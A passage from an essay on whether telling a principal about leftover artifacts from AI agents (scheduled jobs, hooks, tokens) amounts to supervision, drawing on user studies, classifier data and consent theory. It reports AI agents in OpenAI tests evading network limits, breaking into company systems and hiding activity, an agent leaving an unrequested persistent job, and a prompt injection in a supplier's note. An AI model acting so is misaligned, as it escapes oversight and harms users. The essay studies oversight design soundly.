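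Reversible measures change this calculation by reducing *L*. The platform can disable a scheduled job without deleting it, or move a file to a holding folder. In the database experiment, the same instruction caused no permanent loss on Cassandra and ClickHouse, where dropped tables could be restored. But ClickHouse allows this for only eight minutes by default, and Kaya and colleagues tried restoring them within seconds. A small shop would need a much longer holding period, since the owner might not notice something was missing until the end of the month.

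The platform can therefore reasonably presume that an undeclared artifact is unsupervised, and should pause it if it can act, spend money or use a credential. Inert files can be left alone until someone investigates. The presumption should apply only where a tag or log shows that the agent made the artifact. Otherwise, the platform might disable the shop owner's own backup job.

Reconciliation also creates a loophole in the notice rule. When the scan finds the hook and the platform tells the shop owner about it, she has received notice, so on a literal reading the hook may stay. An agent could therefore declare nothing and rely on the platform to notify her. To prevent this, the rule would have to count only notices sent before the scan.

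## Do people still read the notices when there are many?

A complete and honest list of leftover artifacts doesn't help the shop owner if she doesn't read it. People pay less attention to notices as they get more of them, which is called disclosure fatigue. If the notice rule only requires sending a message, every artifact on the list is allowed to stay whether or not anyone read and understood it.

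### Why attention falls

Repetition is the most studied reason people read notices less carefully. They look less closely at a message that resembles the last one. If nearly every notice concerns a harmless file, skipping one is nearly always the right decision. Careful reading also brings no visible reward. If the shop owner reads a notice and cancels an unused token, she never sees the break-in she may have prevented, and on an ordinary day ignoring every notice would have the same result.

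*Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026) describes how missing feedback affected North Korean defectors in China, a far more dangerous setting. Some participants relaxed their precautions after a long period without visible harm, although they understood the threat no better than before. As with a forgotten token, the harm could come long after the act that caused it.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings and found that visual processing dropped sharply after only the second exposure. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention fell during the week and only partly recovered overnight. In their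 three-week field experiment, people also became less likely to heed permission warnings when installing phone apps. Warnings that kept changing their appearance slowed the decline in both experiments. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* also reviews an earlier experiment in which only 14% of participants immediately noticed when the contents of a familiar dialog changed. Habituation can also spread between systems. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) reports that people remembered earlier warnings and applied them to other websites, so the shop owner may be tired of notices before her agent sends one.

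### The case against mandated disclosure

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011), and in a later book, that laws requiring disclosure generally fail. Their essay for The Regulatory Review, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), distinguishes overload, which is too much information in one notice, from accumulation, which is too many notices. Fixing overload doesn't fix accumulation. In their example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a better mortgage form that scored well in laboratory tests, but a borrower signing for a real mortgage receives at least 50 forms, including the bureau's.

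Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare attention to a common pasture. Each lawmaker who requires a disclosure uses up some of it without considering how much the others have already used. Noting decades of attempts to simplify disclosures, they conclude that lawmakers should stop requiring them, even if nothing replaces them.

The makers of AI agents are in much the same position as those lawmakers, because each designs its notices without knowing how many others the shop owner gets. Unlike a government agency, a platform that runs all her agents can see all the notices and reduce their number.

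The main reply is *TMI?* (Bubb), a review of the book by Ryan Bubb, a law professor at New York University. Bubb accepts that disclosure often fails to improve careful decisions, because people often don't decide carefully. But he argues that some disclosures work by influencing people's quick judgements in a particular direction, and that the main critique doesn't apply to those. He therefore rejects a presumption against disclosure and wants researchers to test which disclosures work. A red label reading "changes prices you type" might make the shop owner stop even if she skipped the rest of the message. The notice rule also has an effect even if nobody reads the notices, because an agent that must send a list has to compile one.

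### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The largest body of data on how people respond to an agent's messages concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has usually asked for permission before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

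Neither number proves that people had stopped reading. As Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and someone who studied each one might approve nearly as many. The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't establish a trend either, because the company doesn't explain how it counted in either case. Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so people evidently do respond to some messages. But users may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure vigilance alone.

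Anthropic also tested this directly, hiring 1,053 people through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the test, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

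The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. A classifier, a model that judges whether to block an action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed, so both caught 137 and both missed 110. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

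The decline fits disclosure fatigue, but fatigue within a session can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have arrived with the habit of clicking "yes", or not cared about a project that wasn't theirs. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

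Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, as it published the results in the announcement that made the classifier the default in Claude Code on several paid plans. In October, it said it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. The 13.6% comes from people with nothing at stake, so it is a poor guide to how well a careful owner reviews her own systems. Simon Willison notes on his weblog that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past the classifier. In March, Anthropic had written that the classifier did not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

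### Developers who gave up on the records

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all looked alike. Another, who had three hours to deliver something, said they read none of the code and only tested whether the result worked.

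The study also covers records, which are closer to an inventory of leftovers than prompts are. Coding agents show their reasoning as they work, and 42.1% of respondents sometimes cut short or skipped their review of it because of time, fatigue or too much information. Yet 57.9% wanted persistent logs of what the agent had done. Both results make sense if people want a record to consult when something goes wrong, not one to read every day. A record used that way has the same limits as notice on request.

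The volunteers were describing themselves, and people tend to overstate how careful they are, so Salerno and colleagues think the 33.6% is probably too low.

### Rules set in advance

If people tire of deciding case by case, they could write a permission policy once instead. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who, like the shop owner, had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including email, an airport trip and the tidying up afterwards. The day's goals required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

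One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first. It let eight through and sent ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
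|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

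The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask" and then approved overreach actions when the assistant asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Before the simulation, participants had also said which actions an assistant should never take. Those actions later came up in 56 prompts, and participants approved 24 of them.

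The group with standing rules saw fewer prompts than the group that decided on everything, but approved more overreach, which doesn't fit a simple account of fatigue. Yan's data can't show why, partly because the group with standing rules only saw the actions they had chosen to be asked about. Yan also recruited extra people for that group alone late in the study, though the result was similar without them. The session was a simulation lasting about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at risk. Participants felt equally in control under all three arrangements.

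### From approvals to notices

These studies mostly measure permission, where a person decides whether an agent may act. None tested a notice about something an agent had left behind.

Notices could do worse than permission prompts, because a prompt holds up the work until someone answers, whereas a line in a closing message can scroll past. Similarly, according to *On the Feasibility of Fine-Grained TLS Security Configurations in Web Browsers* (2018), browser warnings that interrupt people and require an action work better than passive signs such as the padlock beside a web address.

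Notices could also do better than prompts. People click through prompts partly to get the agent moving again, and one of Salerno's interviewees complained about having to click something every ten seconds. Nobody has to dismiss Friday's list to get on with work, so the shop owner can read it when she has time. Prompts also tend to show a command instead of its effect, which a notice can describe in plain words. Zhong and colleagues found this to be a factor in 31 of their 290 reports. And many of an agent's actions leave nothing behind, so there should be fewer notices than prompts. Developers may also already be checking after the agent has finished. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers reviewed a coding agent's work afterwards more than they watched it live.

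If the shop owner isn't paying attention, the artifact stays, whether they approve it without reading or ignore a notice about it. But the 13.6% can't be used to estimate how many notices people would act on. That would require a test with notices.

### A day with 120 notices

A year later, the shop owner has five agents, which handle stock, bookkeeping, advertising, customer email and the website. Each finishes four tasks a day, and each task leaves four inert files and two artifacts that can act or give access to something, such as a job, a hook or a token. Under a literal notice rule, she receives 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 notices a day. Suppose two of them concern something she would want removed.

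Two experiments suggest how long she would need, though both timed decisions about actions rather than the reading of notices. In Yan's experiment, participants who approved every action took about eight seconds for each. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 16 seconds with an ordinary approval prompt and 33 seconds with a screen that spelled out the consequence. At eight seconds each, 120 notices would take her 16 minutes a day. At 33 seconds each, they would take 66 minutes, which averages 33 minutes of reading for each notice that matters.

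More agents also mean more work for the same reader. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that fatigue compounds when one reviewer has to judge the work of many agents. The paper's relationship between workload and reliability comes from a simulation and has not yet been tested with real reviewers.

There are four obvious ways to cut the pile.

| Remedy | Messages a day | Reading time at 33 seconds each |
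|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 66 minutes |
| Exempt inert files | 40 | 22 minutes |
| One summary per task | 20 | 11 minutes, if six items take no longer to read than one |
| Standing rules | 73 | 40 minutes |
| Notices for exceptions only | About 2 | About 1 minute |

The figure for standing rules assumes the same reduction in messages that Yan measured in prompts, from 18 to 10.9. The last row uses error rates that Anthropic published in March for its classifier, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of Claude overstepping. Applied to 118 harmless artifacts and two unwanted ones, those rates give about 0.5 false alarms and 1.7 correct ones a day.

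### Exempting inert files

A threshold would require notice only for artifacts that can do something. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar approach to approvals that sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Sorting too coarsely blocks safe actions, and sorting too finely makes the system hard to maintain.

Exempting leftovers is difficult because a file's status can change without anyone touching it, as the cached price list's did when the agent added the hook. A platform would therefore have to recheck the exemption whenever it records a new dependency. Memory files should never qualify, because the model may follow what they contain.

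An exemption based on location would be simpler but would hide more. In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent edit files in the project folder without consulting the classifier, because programmers can review those edits with version control. The shop owner has no version control, and her hook is inside a spreadsheet in her own folder, so a similar exemption would cover it.

Some inert files are still worth knowing about. A copied customer list does nothing on the disk, but it is one more copy that someone could steal, and under the threshold she would never hear of it.

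### One summary per task

Combining the six notices into one message interrupts the shop owner less often and puts related artifacts side by side. It also makes it easier to hide a disclosure in a long text, as Sears did on the 75th line of its licence agreement.

Hossain and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether summaries help. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an agent, half of which were malicious. With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. With the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. Another version contained the same facts as the log but opened with the user's restriction and briefly summarized the combined effect of the steps. With this version, they approved 24.2%.

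Most of the improvement therefore came from having the facts, and the benefit of the summary is uncertain. After adjustment, the summary did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Half the requests the volunteers saw were malicious, which is rarely true of real agents' requests, so the volunteers had more reason to be alert than the shop owner would.

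When the danger arose over several steps, the summary did no better than the log, and participants approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either version. The shop owner's stale prices arose this way. The summary "price updates set up for your spreadsheet" would be accurate but would hide the whole problem.

The source of the summary also matters. Hossain's came from a monitor that recorded what the agent did, whereas an agent's closing message is its own account. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends checking such accounts against the raw logs. Few owners will do this themselves, since most of these logs are meant for developers tracking down faults, according to *HANSEL* (2026). Having several sources of evidence would also help. When Wu and colleagues asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review finished tasks that contained errors, the users succeeded mainly when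 they compared several sources. Some errors were impossible to spot from the final output alone.

### Standing rules for notices

The shop owner could tell the platform once which leftovers she wants to hear about. Judging by Yan's participants, she would probably choose "tell me" for almost everything, so she would still get most of the notices.

A rule that does settle the matter hides every case it covers, including cases she didn't imagine when she wrote it. Claude Code users have set very broad rules. By Anthropic's count, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, text commands that can do almost anything on a computer. Some surely knew what they were giving up, but others may only have wanted the prompts to stop. That is why Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. For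 the same reason, a platform shouldn't infer from 50 ignored notices that she never wants another.

Yan suggests narrower rules, such as ones limited to a particular recipient. A rule for leftovers might read, "Don't tell me about scheduled jobs that change only files made for the task and end on the date I gave." Under that rule, the shop owner would have heard about her hourly job, since it had no end date and changed a spreadsheet she also edits by hand. But a person with no technical training is unlikely to think of those conditions.

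### Notices for exceptions only

The platform could instead send no notice unless a classifier finds something wrong. Claude Code's auto mode is close to this, and its default rules block an agent from installing persistence such as cron jobs or keys for remote login. A classifier with the same rules would probably have stopped the shop owner's hourly job, unless it took her request for updated prices as permission. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had made this kind of mistake. It had identified the danger but accepted something the user had said as consent to an action it didn't really cover. It could easily treat "until Friday" as consent to a job that never ends.

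An exception doesn't always reach the user, either. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude normally looks for a safer way to continue, though it may ask the user. The software falls back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

If the shop owner then hears nothing, either nothing is wrong or the classifier missed something, and the owner can't tell which. With two unwanted artifacts a day and a 17% miss rate, the classifier would miss about seven of the 40 that appear in 20 working days. A reader who caught only 5%, like Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts, would miss 38. The classifier does better in this comparison, but both rates come from decisions about commands, and the 5% comes from people whose own systems were not at risk.

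People can also judge messages poorly when there are fewer of them. Under automated review in Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven cases of overreach to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them.

A platform could measure whether people still read its notices. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. Similarly, the platform might add a harmless job that the shop owner never asked for to her list once a month. If she leaves it there three months in a row, the platform has learned that its notices aren't working and can stop treating her silence as agreement.

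## What if the principal cannot understand the notice?

Planting a harmless job in the shop owner's list would show whether she reads the list, but not whether she understands it. Someone who skims may still take in "a program changes your prices every hour", while someone else can read "OAuth token retained, read scope" three times without understanding it. Sending fewer notices helps a tired reader, but not a careful one who doesn't know what the words mean.

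### Two notices for one job

Suppose the agent's message on Friday contains one of these two notices about the hourly job. The first names the command:

> Added cron entry: 0 * * * * /home/shop/agent/sale/sync_prices.sh

The second describes the effects:

> Every hour, a program on the shop's laptop replaces the prices in your stock spreadsheet, including any you typed in, with your supplier's prices. It will keep running after the sale and after you close this window. You can stop it by replying "stop price updates". This will also remove the part that fills in prices when you open the spreadsheet.

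The first notice is accurate. The shop owner's nephew would know that the number and four asterisks mean "at the start of every hour" and that the rest is the location of a script. He could then delete the job, though he would have to open the script to find out that it overwrites typed prices. The shop owner can't understand the notice, so she can only decide whether to trust the agent, which she could have done without it.

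With the second notice she can decide whether she still wants her supplier's prices after Friday, and whether she minds losing the ones she typed herself. She might ask for a version that leaves typed prices alone. But this notice is easier to get wrong. The first is a copy of a line on the computer, while the second is a prediction of what a program will do, and an agent that hadn't thought about typed prices would leave out the part she needs.

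A notice can put the effects at the top and the exact command underneath for anyone who wants to check. Hossain and colleagues built a similar approval screen. It links each statement about consequences to the recorded events that support it, and is supposed to show where evidence is missing.

### What informed consent adds to disclosure

Medicine has the same problem, since a doctor can disclose every risk of an operation to a patient who understands none of them. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two meanings of informed consent. In one, it is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form. In the other, it is an autonomous authorization, which means the patient authorizes the procedure intentionally, with substantial understanding and without being under someone else's control.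 A patient who signs the form without understanding the procedure has consented only in the first sense.

Patients usually gain understanding through disclosure, but a patient who already knew the facts could consent without it. On this account, she must understand that she is authorizing something and what she is authorizing, including the foreseeable results of agreeing and of refusing. Her understanding is "substantial" if she knows what matters to the decision, even if she doesn't know everything a surgeon knows.

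*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes informed consent in a list of fifty older safeguards that might guide the control of AI. It presents the list as analogies, not as evidence that the safeguards would work for AI. It adds that consent counts only if the person could have refused. By that standard, a notice on Friday comes too late for the week the job has already run.

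Understanding matters even when a rule only requires the agent to tell the principal, because a message she can't understand gives her no reason to object.

### Three questions for the shop owner

A practical test follows from this. The principal understands an artifact well enough if she can answer three questions about it:

1. What will it do next?
2. What can it reach?
3. How can I stop it?

The first two cover the nature of the artifact and its foreseeable consequences. The third keeps refusal possible after she has agreed.

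She should answer in her own words, as some doctors ask patients to explain their instructions back to them. But she could still repeat a phrase from the notice without understanding it, so it works better to ask about a particular situation, such as "You type in a new price at ten past three. What will the spreadsheet show at a quarter past four?" After the first notice she would have to guess, but if she now replies "my supplier's price", she has understood the hourly job.

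Her answer to the third question is correct only if the method she names stops both the hourly job and the hook. "Delete the hourly job" is a plausible but wrong answer, because the hook would go on copying in old prices.

For some artifacts, such as a memory file or a scheduled job that starts a new agent session each morning, nobody could answer the first question. The principal can still decide sensibly if the answer to the second question is narrow enough. A principal who knows that the morning session can read her calendar, but can't send messages or spend money, doesn't need to predict what it will write. The less predictable an artifact is, the more tightly the platform has to limit its reach before she can pass the test.

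Asking three questions about every leftover artifact would make the notices more work for owners, so the platform should ask only about artifacts that can act, spend money or use a credential, and perhaps only once for each type. A wrong answer doesn't have to count against the owner. If most owners get the same question wrong, the company should rewrite the notice.

### Four ways to show the same request

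No experiment has given such a test to people who received notices about leftovers. The closest is Hossain and colleagues' study of approval screens, which measured comprehension as well as decisions.

In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, has approved the auditor as a recipient, and sees an ordinary file name. Even a careful user could not tell from the request that sending the file would break the original instruction.

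The 80 volunteers each used one of four screens, with 20 people to a screen. Each made 12 decisions, six on legitimate requests and six on unsafe ones, for 960 decisions in all.

| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
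| Exact action | The description and the action's exact details | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | Also the user's original instructions and every earlier step, in order of time | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequences | The same facts as the log, organised around their combined effect | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Comprehension was higher for each screen in the table than for the one above it. The last two screens held identical facts, so any difference between them comes from the arrangement. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the last screen's arrangement raised comprehension by about five percentage points, but the plausible range runs from four points worse to 15 points better, so it may have made no difference. They are a little more certain that it saved time, at about five seconds per decision. Participants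 found both of these screens much more demanding than the ordinary prompt.

The better screens also led people to refuse more legitimate requests. This matters more in ordinary use, where few requests are unsafe. Suppose only ten of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and people approve at the same rates. With the consequence screen, people would refuse about three more unsafe requests and about 58 more legitimate ones than with the ordinary prompt. That may still be worthwhile if an unsafe request could do serious damage, but the shop owner would often lose a job she wanted.

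Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. It did better than the log in long, 12-step workflows, where participants approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests, compared with 20 of 60 with the log. It did not help when the danger lay in steps that depended on one another. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to convey such a chain, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation. For the shop owner, one conditional sentence might be enough: "If you remove only the hourly program, the spreadsheet will keep filling in the last prices it downloaded."

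The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. They describe the results as exploratory.

### Effects that never reach the code

Even a principal with professional training could miss a leftover scheduled job or outside account by reading only the code an agent writes. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They asked separately about reviewing an agent's code and approving the actions it takes along the way. A command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without changing a line of the finished program.

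Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The developers were most cautious about letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% often approved without close review. They were least cautious about letting it access the internet and outside services, which 36% often approved without close review.

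Those figures are about attention, but the survey also covered understanding. Although the developers had the training to understand the code, half agreed that they sometimes approved it without fully understanding it, because rewriting it would take too long.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, though a one-time survey can't show whether developers heard about the problems before or after they began approving actions this way.

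Developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line lists of changes to a program, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. They propose that agents preview what an action will change, but present the benefit as a hypothesis to test. Only 41 of the 203 developers kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

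The survey relied on developers' own reports and didn't ask which commands they had approved in advance through their settings. Approving a familiar, low-risk command without studying it can also be reasonable, so the survey can't show how many of these approvals were mistakes.

### Seen in May, understood in July

Specialists can also notice something and fail to understand it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around restrictions on their network access and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings of a route to losing control of AI. Citing the panel's brief, Rosenbacke and colleagues write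 that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, an outage caused by the agents led to a security investigation and tighter controls before OpenAI understood the full scale of the problem. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that researchers dealing with an outage wiped the agents' shared message board without knowing it existed. OpenAI later acknowledged that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

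Understanding the cause took longer still. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones that conflicted with their makers' intentions, to solve hard tasks. The two explanations call for different remedies, because closing a gap in the network would fix the security problem but not the misalignment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives overlooked cybersecurity basics as the immediate lesson, but is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

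The engineers had a harder case than the shop owner's, because nobody had sent them a clear notice and the agents tried to hide some of what they did. The problem is also easier to see in hindsight, since a large company probably sees a lot of odd traffic that turns out to be harmless. But the engineers were far better placed than a shop owner to ask what the activity would do next and what it could reach, and they still took about two months to find out. When the shop owner's prices vanish on Saturday, she might just as reasonably blame a fault in the spreadsheet.

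### A reviewer who acts for the owner

Notices that describe an artifact's effects are the easiest remedy, and the platform can generate many of them from its own records. They work best for artifacts that do the same thing every time, and less well for long chains of dependencies or jobs that leave decisions to a model.

If the shop owner can't understand a notice, she could appoint someone qualified to read it for her, such as a computer contractor. Other fields do this routinely. Rosenbacke and colleagues' list of safeguards includes licensed engineers who sign drawings in their own names, and separate teams that check software on which astronauts' lives depend. Those teams have their own managers and budget. By the same reasoning, the contractor shouldn't be employed by the company that sells the agent.

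The contractor can answer the three questions, but whether a typed price should survive the next hourly run is a business decision for the shop owner. It would help if he found out what the job does, explained it to her in a sentence or two, and let her choose.

This remedy conflicts with a strict version of the notice rule, under which knowledge held only by an agent does not count. The contractor is legally the principal's agent, so his knowledge would not count either. The drafter would need an exception for a reviewer the principal has chosen for this purpose, and should probably exclude from it anyone who also operates the AI agent.

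Cost is the larger obstacle. With five agents, the shop owner would have about 40 new artifacts a day that can act or give access to something. At five minutes each, a contractor would need more than three hours a day to review them. The owner could afford to have only a few reviewed, such as those with access to her bank account. As the developers and OpenAI's engineers showed, a qualified reviewer without enough time or the right records may understand little more than she does.

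### A second AI that explains

A second AI model could explain every notice to the owner in seconds, at any hour, and answer questions such as what happens if she types in a price at ten past three.

The obvious objection is that this only moves her trust to another system. If she can't tell whether the first agent's notice is right, she can't tell whether the explanation is right either, and a fluent explanation may make her overconfident. Hossain and colleagues raise this problem about their own screen, calling its statement of consequences "a new point of trust". They haven't tested whether people notice when the statement is wrong, and propose this as a necessary next study. Similarly, Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the legal maxim that one witness is no witness to one model checking another.

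But the owner has to trust somebody in any case. She already relies on the agent, the platform and perhaps her nephew. A second system is worth having if it makes different mistakes from the first and someone can check its work.

The first condition matters because a second AI is of little use if it fails where the first one does. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose 10% of the agent's notices are misleading and the second AI catches 80% of those, leaving 2%. If it also garbles 3% of the accurate notices, that adds 2.7%, so the principal ends up with a misleading account 4.7% of the time. Now suppose the two models share a blind spot that covers half of the misleading notices, and the second AI catches 80% of the rest. The total rises to 8.7%, hardly better than the 10% without a second AI. If it garbled 5% of the accurate notices instead of 3%, the total would be 10.5%, and she would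 be worse off than without it.

Using a model from a different company should reduce shared mistakes, though it may not remove them. The second model also needs the platform's own records, because with only the agent's message it could reword the notice more plainly but couldn't discover that the agent had left out the hook. An attacker could still hide instructions to the second model inside a script, so that model should have no power to approve or change anything. The oversight agent at the University of Cincinnati ran on a different model and had the raw data, and its clean-up was still incomplete.

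Checking is more promising where the explanation comes from a simpler program. The monitor behind Hossain's screens follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model when it checks an action. In a separate test on 120 scripted violations, it detected 107, missed seven and reported that it couldn't tell in six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless cases. When the researchers withheld some of its records, it caught only 64% of the violations that arose over several steps, down from 86%. These figures come from the monitor's designers and are based on invented tasks, but nobody could calculate such rates for an owner's sense that an agent seems reliable. The six "unknown" answers are also useful because the platform could pass those cases to the contractor.

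If neither the shop owner nor anyone acting for her can answer the three questions, it may be easier to change the artifact than to explain it. The agent could list the supplier's prices in a separate column beside hers and set the job to delete itself on Friday evening. She would have to copy the prices she wanted into her own column, which is less convenient than what she asked for, but the notice would need only two sentences: "Until Friday evening, a program shows your supplier's prices next to yours. It never changes your prices."

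## Does knowing about an artifact amount to supervising it?

Suppose the agent's closing message on Friday describes all four leftovers, and after reading it the shop owner can say what each one will do, what it can reach and how to stop it. She now knows everything a notice could tell her, so the notice rule would let all four stay. But to supervise them, she has to be able to see, judge and stop what they do, and to answer for it, for as long as they exist.

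### The case for the notice rule

The strongest argument for the rule is that people can't stop something they don't know exists. When the shop owner's new prices vanished on Saturday, she owned the laptop and could have asked her nephew to delete the job that afternoon, but she didn't know the job existed. The research group in Cincinnati was in the same position with the skill directories it overlooked for three days.

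Notice is also easy to give and to check. A platform can write most of a notice from its own records, so the main burden is the time it takes to read. Reconciliation can then expose a breach. Rules about harm or approval are harder to enforce, because someone would have to decide whether a wrong price counts as harm, or whether "thanks, looks good" approved the hook as well as the spreadsheet.

Finally, the rule makes failing to declare an artifact a violation in itself. Suppose the shop owner finds an undeclared hook in November and complains. Without the rule, the company behind the agent can answer that the hook served her request and did little damage, and she has to dispute both claims. With the rule, she only has to show that nobody told her. This is useful because an AI agent's intentions are hard to establish, and an agent that forgot the hook has broken the same rule as one that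 hid it.

These arguments show that ignorance of an artifact hinders supervision, but they don't show that knowledge of it is enough for supervision. Notice is sufficient only if knowing about an artifact amounts to supervising it, and necessary only if a principal can't supervise an artifact she doesn't know about.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists have worked out what a human overseer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

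- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including the risk and an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes keeping her attention on the task.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and gives suitable weight to the interests of users and other people affected.

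On their account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Notice contributes only to epistemic access, and some notices, such as "OAuth token retained", don't provide even that.

Sterz and colleagues reached these conditions by argument rather than experiment, and they describe the evidence on whether human oversight works as mixed. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, because a factory robot needs closer oversight than a spreadsheet. They mainly discuss people whose job is to oversee high-risk systems. The shop owner has no such job, but the definition is broad enough to cover other roles.

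### Knowing without being able to act

Suppose the agent recorded the token for the supplier account but not the password. The shop owner knows that the account exists and what it is for, but she can't close it. She has epistemic access without causal power, so Sterz and colleagues would call her a mere observer.

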